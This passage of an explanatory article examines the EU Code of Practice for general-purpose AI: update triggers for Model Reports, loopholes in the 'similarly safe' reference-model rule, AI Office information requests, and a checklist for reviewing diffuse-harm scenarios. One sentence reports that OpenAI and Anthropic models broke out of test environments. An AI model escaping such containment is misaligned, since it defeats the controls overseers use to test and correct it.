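A sign is only useful if crossing its limit leads to action. Under Measure 7.2, the Model Report has to list the foreseeable conditions under which the provider's reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. If the provider includes its limits there, crossing one is a ground for updating the report under Measure 7.6. A provider that lists no conditions can let use grow for a long time before anyone asks whether the change is "material". The most capable models also need a new report every six months, but a provider can skip it if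 the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed. These may all stay the same while a chatbot's audience triples.

Appendix 2.2 creates a similar gap between one model and the next. A signatory may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" only if it foresees no "materially different" scenario, finds no higher benchmark scores, and knows of no difference from the reference model, or other reasonable ground, that suggests a material increase in risk. Models that qualify are exempt from some reporting and some outside testing.

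Suppose the new model is slightly less capable than the old one but comes preinstalled on 50 million phones. Its benchmark scores would not show an increase in risk. But Appendix 1.3 lists the number of users as a source of risk, so it should count as a reasonable ground for believing that the risk has increased. Whether it also makes the scenario "materially different" depends on how the provider wrote the scenario. "The chatbot leans towards one party" is equally true of both models. Including the number of people, as in "the chatbot leans towards one party and a million voters ask it for advice", solves this problem because the scenario may then be true only of the new model.

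The choice of reference model also needs checking. Under Appendix 2.1, a model that was on the market before the Code was published can serve as a safe reference without having gone through the Code's assessment, as long as the provider knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. If nobody has looked for a diffuse harm, the lack of such grounds is very weak evidence that the risk is acceptable.

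### What the AI Office has asked for

The AI Office's first formal requests for information, sent on 24 August 2026, give some idea of what it expects. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, says the Office had been very cooperative and now expected companies to have their documentation drafted. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, which requires them to assess and reduce that risk. According to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), the requests went to more than 30 companies and are a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

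The Commission asked companies how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety advice, and how they monitor use after release, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The monitoring question applies directly to diffuse harms. A provider that could describe only its searches for hackers and fraudsters would have little to say about effects on elections or hiring.

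Later requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic after their models had broken out of test environments. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel contributed questions, including what the companies had changed in their risk assessments as a result. That question is sensible after an incident, but diffuse harms rarely produce one, so a provider has to choose its own occasions for revising the assessment, such as an election or a large new contract.

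The published accounts include no question about scenarios for diffuse harms. That could change, because the panel has begun planning work on harmful manipulation and "socio-technical risks". The European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues the AI Office's "first tool of choice" for assessing compliance. In the meantime, a signatory that wants to replace tiers with unusual criteria would do well to present them in such a dialogue before relying on them for a release.

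### Checking a scenario

A reviewer may receive a draft like this one: "By 2030, heavy use of AI assistants weakens public trust in experts. Probability: moderate. Severity: high." The draft has three flaws, though it sounds plausible and many readers would approve it. It has no mechanism, because nothing in it connects using an assistant with distrusting a doctor. It has no baseline, although trust in experts was already rising or falling in many countries before anyone had an assistant. It also can't be proved wrong, since the writer could interpret almost any survey result in 2030 as weakened trust.

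The writer could repair it with the example of the health agency's assistant. After an update, the assistant tells more people with urgent symptoms to wait. Some of them become seriously ill and warn their families against the agency. Within a year, the share of people who follow the agency's vaccination advice falls two percentage points more in regions where many people use the assistant than in regions where few do. The regions with few users serve as a baseline, though an imperfect one, because the regions may differ in other ways. If the gap between them doesn't widen, the scenario was wrong about the size of the effect or how it would come about.

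The table lists these three failures along with others that are common in scenarios for diffuse harms.

| Failure | What the reviewer can do |
|---|---|
| No mechanism | Delete each step in turn. If the conclusion still reads just as well, the steps were decoration. |
| No baseline | Recalculate the harm with a second, equally defensible baseline. |
| Nothing that could prove it wrong | Ask for a number and a date, and for the result that would make the writer drop the scenario. |
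| Severity rated for one user | Multiply by the number of people exposed. |
| Only the effect of withdrawal reported | Ask how much harm passes through the model and what correcting it would achieve. |
| Growth in use ignored | Increase the number of users tenfold and see whether any criterion responds. |
| Only reinforcing effects | Ask who would notice the harm, and what they would do about it. |

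A reviewer with more time can remove the estimate and ask a colleague to make a new one from the rest of the scenario. If the two estimates differ by a factor of two, the scenario is probably specific enough. If they differ by a factor of a hundred, the two estimators should compare their inputs one by one until they find the input responsible for the difference, because the provider needs to measure that input next.
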